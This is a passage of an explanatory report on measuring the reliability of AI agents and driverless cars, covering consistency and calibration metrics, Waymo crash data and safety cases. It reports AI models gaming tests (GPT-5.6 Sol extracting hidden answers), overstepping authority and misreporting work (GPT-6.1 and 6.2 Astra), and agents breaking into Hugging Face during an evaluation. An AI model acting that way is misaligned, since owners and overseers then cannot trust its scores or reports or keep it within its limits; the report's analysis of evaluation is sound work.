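
Which agent is better depends on the work. If a program can check the results and a failed attempt does no damage, the owner can run the variable agent again. Retrying is a worse option when a failure does damage, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer. Running the fixed agent again never helps, but once its owner has found the one task in ten that it always fails, she can give that task to an employee.

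pass^k describes repeated attempts at the *same* task, and it is easy to mistake it for the chance of getting through a varied day's work. If eight requests arrive at random from the ten kinds, the fixed agent has a 90% chance of being able to do each one, so it completes all eight 43% of the time, exactly like the variable agent.

Pan and colleagues, who approach AI from reliability engineering, also recommend reporting whether all k attempts succeed, because they think average accuracy measures only capability.

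### Robustness to rewording, faults and new formats

The researchers calculate robustness as a ratio:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions ÷ ordinary success rate

with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when customers phrase their requests differently has a robustness of 0.75.

For the rewording test, a language model rewrote each instruction five times in the way people type, with abbreviations, missing words and small mistakes. The format test changed the date style, switched from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock, and renamed database fields. The fault test simulated problems such as time-outs and server errors.

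A ratio of totals can hide many changes in individual results. An agent that solved only tasks 1 to 50 with the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 with the new wording would score 1, although the result of every task had changed.

The fault test may also be milder than it sounds. The test software triggers a fault on 20% of the agent's tool calls. But in the researchers' published outline of the program, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.105. If the actual program followed this outline, the agents faced a lasting error on only about 2% of their calls.

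### "Predictability" as the agent's judgement of itself

The Princeton study uses "predictability" to mean how well an agent judges its own success. After finishing a task, the agent gets the full record of what it did and rates, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the work is correct. The measure therefore covers only the agent's own forecast of whether its finished work will pass.

An outsider deciding whether to give the agent a task needs a forecast before the agent starts. The agent's confidence comes too late for that decision, but it can help her decide whether to accept the result or have someone check it. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because most customers of commercial models can't access the models' internal probabilities.

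To measure calibration, the researchers sort the runs into groups by stated confidence, calculate the gap between confidence and success in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in group b and N is the total. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in 60 runs, of which 48 succeed, and 50% confident in 40 runs, of which 20 succeed. The first group has a gap of 10 percentage points and the second has none, so the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94.

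Good calibration does not show that an agent can tell its failures from its successes, so the researchers also measure discrimination, the ranking score used for ADeLe's forecasts. Here it is the chance that the agent was more confident about a run that succeeded than about one that failed.

The researchers' overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence gets 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79. One that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence gets about 0.95. Neither agent's confidence distinguishes its failures from its successes, and the second scores higher only because it fails less often. The score therefore depends on raw accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. Discrimination is more useful to an owner who wants to know which work to check.

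### Broken rules and the harm they do

An agent can break a rule while completing a task. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that changes a booking for a caller who has given the booking reference, without verifying the caller's identity. The booking does belong to the caller and the database ends up correct, so τ-bench would record a success. But an agent that skips verification would also let anyone who guessed a reference change someone else's booking.

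The study therefore has separate measures for rule-following. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. For the other tasks, the worst violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the harm score is 1 minus the average severity. The two combine into

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The last term is the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in four tasks out of 100, three times with a severity of 0.25 and once with a severity of 1. The average severity is about 0.44, the harm score is 0.56, and safety is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or about 0.98. The agent would get this high safety score even if the most severe violation was deleting a customer's records.

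For this reason the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They treat a decline in safety as a separate reason not to use an agent. They also accept that a language model used as a judge can make mistakes.

### What the study found

Success rates rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but the overall reliability score rose much less. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, while on GAIA they use the open web, where much more can go wrong.

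Consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, particularly on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models being able to solve a problem in more ways, which makes them vary more. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail more often, and a model that fails a task every time counts as consistent. The researchers give this second reason for some models' higher consistency on GAIA's hardest questions.

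Nearly all the models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording caused more problems. Most of the leading models did almost as well on τ-bench when customers phrased their requests differently. Several did considerably worse on GAIA when questions were reworded, though, probably because an agent that slightly misreads a question can start a completely different search.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, with Anthropic's Claude models doing best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and got worse in some of the most recent models. Those agents had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they had got wrong.

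The detailed results for τ-bench are less encouraging than this summary. All the agents were severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models showed modest improvement. For most models, keeping only the runs in which the agent was most confident gave no better results than keeping runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. With most of these models, an airline would have gained little by checking only the runs its agent was unsure about.

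The most recent models broke markedly fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare.

The study gives good evidence that success and consistency did not improve together over the two years studied, but weak evidence of how any current agent compares with another. The τ-bench success rate is based on only 26 tasks, so a single task changes it by almost four percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The researchers also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a different one might change the results. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026 and have since had successors.

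### Would a capable enough agent make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that better models will solve the problem by themselves, but only if those models become perfectly accurate. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence is always 100%. But they note that models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making the tasks harder as models improve. Until models are perfect, two with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter to an owner, as the variable and fixed agents do.

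Under the formula for consistency, the range of possible scores narrows as the average success rate rises. At 70%, the score can be anything from 0.16 to 1. The lowest possible score is 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The objection therefore gets stronger as agents improve. But small differences matter more when an agent handles the same request thousands of times. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would get through 100 repetitions of a task without a failure only 37% of the time, while one that always solved the same 99 tasks out of every 100 would do so for 99% of its tasks.

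The objection is even weaker for rule-following, because an agent could skip every identity check and still have a perfect success rate, as long as it left every database in the required state.

Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Brainstorming needs variety, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly to an unexpected obstacle. The researchers answer that owners can change the weight of each measure or leave some out. This is reasonable, but it makes the single overall score less useful, because an agent that ranks first with one set of weights may not with another. It also lets an owner who likes a particular agent drop the measures on which it does badly, unless she has to choose the weights before seeing the results.

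Some engineers would object to the word "reliability" because in engineering it requires a definition of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions. The researchers say that nobody has yet settled these for AI agents, whose users can ask for almost anything, and they offer their measures as a working substitute. Pan and colleagues think that owners should at least write down what counts as a failure, including unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as well as wrong results. They would count it as a success if a system recognised that it lacked the evidence for a conclusion and passed the case to a person.

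### How cheating changed the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even success is hard to measure when an agent breaks the rules to achieve it. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It reports this length as the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. The horizon also does not measure consistency, because a 50% success rate could mean that the model solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt or that it has an even chance of solving each one.

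METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task does not allow. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate of the model's horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

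| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which made the estimate extremely uncertain. Any estimate above 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The standard method gives a result close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

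How to score cheating depends on what is being measured. An owner who wants working software should count it as failure, because she did not get what she asked for. But that can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass by any means. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated is valid only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample, and they were not.

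METR therefore had to judge the model's capabilities from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

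METR adds that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can affect how often a model cheats. Its figures therefore do not predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat in an ordinary company's work.

METR found the cheating partly reassuring. The model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI shared other incidents it had found, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A fall in detected cheating is good evidence of better behaviour only if testers have reason to think their methods still catch most cheating.

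### Why a high score can go with bad conduct

A test usually checks the result, not how the agent got there. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write a function that calculates sales tax, and three hidden tests each check it on one purchase. An agent that finds the tests can write a function that recognises those three purchases and returns the expected amounts. The function passes every test but is useless for any other purchase.

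An agent that cheats to pass a test could still be perfectly consistent if it cheated the same way every time. An engineer who knew how it behaved could predict both the cheating and the passing score. The agent could therefore score high on success, consistency and predictability without ever doing the job.

Measuring rule-following as well would expose this agent, but two separate averages can still mislead. Here are two agents that each attempt 100 tasks:

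| Result | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and keeps to the rules | 60 | 80 |
| Succeeds by breaking a rule | 20 | 0 |
| Fails but keeps to the rules | 20 | 0 |
| Fails and breaks a rule | 0 | 20 |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Compliance | 80% | 80% |

X and Y have the same success and compliance rates, but X completes 60 tasks within the rules and Y completes 80. If an agent succeeds in 80% of tasks and follows the rules in 80%, the share in which it does both can be anything from 60% to 80%. To measure that share, a tester has to record whether the agent succeeded and whether it followed the rules in each run, then count the runs in which it did both.

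Even then, Y is not obviously the better choice. X breaks rules only when doing so completes the task, so its owner sees 80 finished tasks and may never notice the violations. Y breaks rules on tasks it fails, and people are more likely to investigate failures, but Y's violations may also do more damage.

Pan and colleagues recommend that owners describe an agent's duties as carefully as they would a junior employee's and restrict its access as if they did not trust it at all. A separate program that the agent cannot override should check important actions. For example, an airline could make its booking system refuse any change until the caller has passed an identity check, so that the agent's compliance with that rule would no longer depend on its training.

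### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model was better than its predecessors at doing demanding tasks from start to finish without help. An owner who looked only at success would have had good reason to want it.

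GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It sometimes went ahead with work without the user's permission, and in some cases tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. It also did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for reporting on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

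Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets hard, which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks require a permission the agent does not have. An agent that stops and asks completes 80 tasks by itself. An agent that works around every obstacle completes all 100 but exceeds its authority on 20 of them. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would rank the second agent higher.

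Tests of whether a model stays within its authority can also disagree. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

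Both results can be true, because the tests put the models in different situations. A score of 0% shows that the model respected its limits in one kind of test. An owner whose agent will have other tools and obstacles needs a test that includes them.

In October, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it said was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and any obstacles (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

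Honest reporting still seems to be a problem for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

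OpenAI may have judged this fault milder than in the model it shelved, but the comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show whether it was. Incomplete reports are a practical problem for an owner even when the agent stays within its authority, because she cannot watch every step of a long task and relies on the agent's report to decide what to check. If the agent could not open one of five sales files and the report does not mention it, she may accept a total that leaves out that file's sales. A log that the surrounding software keeps independently of the agent would show her that the file never opened.

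## Driverless cars: how much evidence justifies confidence

Driverless cars have a longer and more public safety record than AI agents. US regulators require companies to report the cars' crashes, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how far its cars have driven, so researchers can compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. The record is good evidence that, in the places where they already drive, Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, new cities, and how the cars will behave around school buses.

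### What a failure-free record proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a failure. If the chance of a failure is F on every mile, and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of such a record is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

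F ≈ 3/n

The fleet's owner can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, just as the lender could claim a success rate of at least 95% after getting all 59 decisions right, since 3/59 is about 5%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about

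3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

That is a minimum, because even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars causing 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths, it could be tested over 580 million miles, and two deaths or fewer in that distance would be enough to show that it was better than human drivers. It would have about an 87% chance of passing.

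Testing the rate of a common event takes much less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that driverless cars match that rate.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum. But that minimum applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparisons. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because car design improved.

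### How Waymo's crash rates compare with people's

Waymo's own researchers have produced many of the comparisons with human drivers. In 2025 they published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that sorted crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had far fewer claims than even drivers of recent cars with driver-assistance systems.

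A more independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. Until 2025, companies had to report any physical contact with a driverless car, however slight, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes. To correct for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted only the 22% they judged reportable, including doubtful cases.

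For Waymo cars with no human driver, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human drivers in the same areas | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Human drivers of recent cars | 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims |
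| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers, adjusted for the streets Waymo uses | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones |

These results support one another less than they seem to, because they cover many of the same miles and all depend on Waymo's mileage figures. But they count crashes in different ways, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

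Chance is unlikely to explain Waymo's lower crash rate. Teoh and colleagues put it at 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, since the human rate is based on about 900,000. Waymo's analysis implies that its cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. The true number of serious-injury crashes involving Waymo's cars may be higher, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time.

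The improvement varies by type of crash. The next table shows how many injury crashes Waymo had by June 2026 and how many it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
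| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest when another vehicle hits its car from behind, probably because the car has little control over the driver following it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 40% reduction could be due to chance.

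### The choice of comparison group

The two most recent analyses use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time and assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and cover a wider area. Both analyses find Waymo safer than human drivers, by 90% in Waymo's and 76% in Teoh and colleagues', but readers should be wary of quoting either percentage as exact.

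Teoh and colleagues point out other limits. Their decisions about which crashes a person would report were subjective. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, fell by a similar amount. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a robotaxi that beats it may still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe".

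Waymo has compared its car with an attentive driver in at least one real collision. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicted a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison covers braking after the child appeared, but doesn't address whether the car should already have been going more slowly near a school. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools.

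### School buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing, other drivers must stop and wait, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing such buses. In December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop arm.

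Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the district had counted at least two dozen by late January, at least four of them since the update. In one case, after Waymo had given an assurance that software updates were in place, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the district quoted by Government Technology.

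According to investigators, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms (Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026)). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

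When a Waymo stops for a school bus, the bus driver has to predict whether it will stay there until the children have crossed. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, and a driver who always predicts that they will stay stopped will nearly always be right. But a child could die if she is wrong. Atlanta's school district told its drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a bus stop. Even an engineer with full access to the software could not have predicted the January incident from the software alone, because the car's behavior depended on a person's answer.

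Waymo says that none of these incidents involved a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Its chief safety officer noted that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. But people drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars do, so those 10,000 violations could represent a lower rate per mile than Waymo's two dozen.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The post-update incidents show that the update did not end the problem,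 but whether it helped is unclear because NHTSA did not publish the total and Waymo was driving more miles each month.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a major power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). People who had watched the cars cross the same junctions every day had little reason to expect this, because they had good information about how the cars behaved when the lights were working but almost none about how they would behave in a blackout.

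Crash statistics capture little of either problem. They include a collision with a stalled Waymo but not the traffic jam behind it, and they omit incidents in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Even if such situations did cause crashes, the average might barely change. Suppose a fleet crashes 80% less often than human drivers on 99.9% of its miles, but five times as often as they do on the other 0.1%. If human drivers are equally likely to crash on both kinds of mile, the fleet's overall rate, as a fraction of theirs, is

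0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 5 ≈ 0.205

The fleet would still have 79.5% fewer crashes, and the average would not show that in some situations it was much more dangerous than a person. When announcing the school-bus recall, Waymo's chief safety officer also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). That figure can be accurate even though the cars needed a recall. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver may reasonably rely on the average, but a school district needs evidence about how the cars behave around school buses.

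### When past miles are a poor guide

The 3/n rule holds only if future miles are like past ones, which may not be true in a new city. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo says that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so its record cannot show how its cars handle snow.

Early results from a new place can mislead in either direction. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that estimate was based on only two crashes. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and its own analysis showed 84% fewer injury crashes.

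The rule also assumes that failures are independent. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a situation that one of them handles badly may cause them all to fail. Imagine 1,000 cars, each of which stalls on one day in 1,000. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day and few people notice. If all the stalls have the same cause, the average is the same, but the whole fleet stops at once on one day in 1,000, which can paralyse a city.

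For faults like this, the number of miles driven matters much less than how many times the cause has occurred. If the cars got through ten power cuts without trouble, the 95% upper limit on the chance of trouble in the next one would still be about 26%, however many millions of miles they had driven in between.

After a software update, miles driven on earlier releases may not be evidence about the current one. Waymo combines results from different releases because separating them would leave too few miles in each group. The combined results are a sensible measure of the service's effect so far, but they are weaker evidence about the newest release.

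Waymo drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. If it changed its software every four weeks and counted only the miles since the last change, it would have about 16 million miles by the next one. With no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3/(16 million), or 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate. Injuries are common enough to reveal a problem much sooner. Over the same distance, Waymo's figures imply about 11 injury crashes, against 60 for human drivers, so a release as bad as the average human driver would be noticeable within weeks.

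### Update opacity

An update can also make a system less predictable to people who had learned how the old version behaved. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which a system gives a different output for the same input after an update and expert users cannot tell why. Users gradually learn when to rely on an AI system and where it tends to go wrong, but after an update that knowledge may be out of date without their realising it.

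The paper concentrates on medicine, but much the same can happen on a road. A bus driver who saw a Waymo set off too early in October 2025 learned something useful, but within a few weeks the company had changed the software. If she assumed the problem was fixed, the January incident would have surprised her, and if she assumed nothing had changed, she would have underestimated the improvement Waymo reports. She also has less information than a doctor, who can at least read the documentation for a diagnostic program.

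Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers track how each update affects the system and tell a group of users when the effect passes a threshold, meaning it is large enough to change how they should rely on the system. They reject announcing every change, because users would have too much to read and would miss the changes that mattered. Stopping updates would leave old faults in place and let the system fall behind as conditions changed. Under their proposal, Waymo could notify school districts whenever a release changed how its cars behaved around buses, and leave out changes to how they park. Choosing the threshold is hard, because a change that looks trivial in the company's tests may greatly affect the safety of a child at a crossing.

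### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

A low death rate is hard to demonstrate because deaths are rare, and the problem is worse for systems that must fail even less often. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered software for systems such as airliners, whose designers may aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that the software meets this target, or more than 340,000 years for a single machine.

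They also showed how little a clean record says about the distant future. Suppose an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, her chance of seeing another t hours without one is

∫ e^(−λt) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t/(2t) = 1/2

where the integral runs over all possible values of λ. A system that has worked for ten years has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of lasting ten more. To justify greater confidence, she needs some other reason to think that failures are rare.

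According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), engineers traditionally justify confidence in a system by studying how it works, listing the ways it could cause harm, and showing how the design removes or limits each one. An assurance case sets out the claims, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claims are about safety.

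A small safety case for school buses might claim that the car will not pass a bus while its signals are active. That claim would depend on several others:

- The car recognises a school bus and its signals in all the light and weather in which it operates.
- Once it has stopped, it stays stopped until the signals are off.
- If it is unsure and asks for help, the remote assistant sees enough to give the right answer.
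- If the answer conflicts with what the car's cameras show, the car waits.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as recordings of buses at dusk or tests of the assistants. In the January incident the car had stopped and sent an assistant the right question, so thousands more tests of whether it could recognise a bus might not have exposed the weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often define a system too narrowly and overlook the people around it. They list the MCAS crashes, in which Boeing relied on pilots to stop a false activation, among failures in which components work correctly but interact badly.

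### Assurance when the system learns from data

Machine learning weakens the traditional method because nobody fully understands how a trained network reaches its output. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to put as little confidence as possible in the AI component and to surround it with simpler "guards" that can block a dangerous action. They contrast this with the "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers try to justify confidence in the AI component itself through careful training and testing. This report uses "trustworthiness" more broadly.

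Guards are hard to build for a driverless car. A guard that stops the car from passing a school bus has to detect the bus, so it probably needs machine learning of its own. Engineers can give the guard different sensors or training data from the driving system, so that it is less likely to make the same mistake. They can also limit the guard to a narrow set of conditions in which they can test it thoroughly.

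Some safeguards don't depend on a car's ability to see. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses were on the road, a rule that a car could follow with only a clock. Waymo refused. The rule would have prevented almost all of these violations, but some passengers would instead have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile.

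Waymo also has a safety case. The company says it uses this case to decide whether a release is safe enough before the cars run it, and later checks that process against the crash record. This is reasonable because the safety case gives grounds, even before a new release has driven many miles, to expect it to be safe, and the crash record can later show that the argument was wrong.

### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

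A company usually writes a safety case when it wants to put a product into service, so its engineers have a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people trying to show that a system is safe are prone to this bias, and should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's written safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. The safety case had added little to the confidence people already had from the operating record.

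Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. A reviewer who reads the four claims about school buses can ask what happens when a remote assistant makes a mistake, but she can do little with an assurance that the car is safe. This reply works only if the reviewer is independent, has access to the evidence and can delay the release. It also helps if the company pays her to find faults and does not decide whether she gets more work.

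Another safeguard is for the company to state in advance what would prove the case wrong. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach to regulation, in which regulators begin with pilot programmes, review the results on a fixed schedule, and change the safety requirements as evidence comes in. Before its November 2025 update, for instance, Waymo could have agreed with Austin's school district that a set number of further violations would mean the fix had failed, and that its cars would then stay off the roads during school-bus hours. The two sides would still have disagreed about how dangerous the cars were, but four more violations would have had a consequence both had already accepted.

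## Autonomous weapons: rules that demand predictability and reliability

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and the words "predictable" and "reliable" appear in several proposals. The proposals differ on who has to predict what the weapon does and on what evidence that prediction requires.

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person specified the type of target beforehand.

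### What the Red Cross, the US and the UN group ask for

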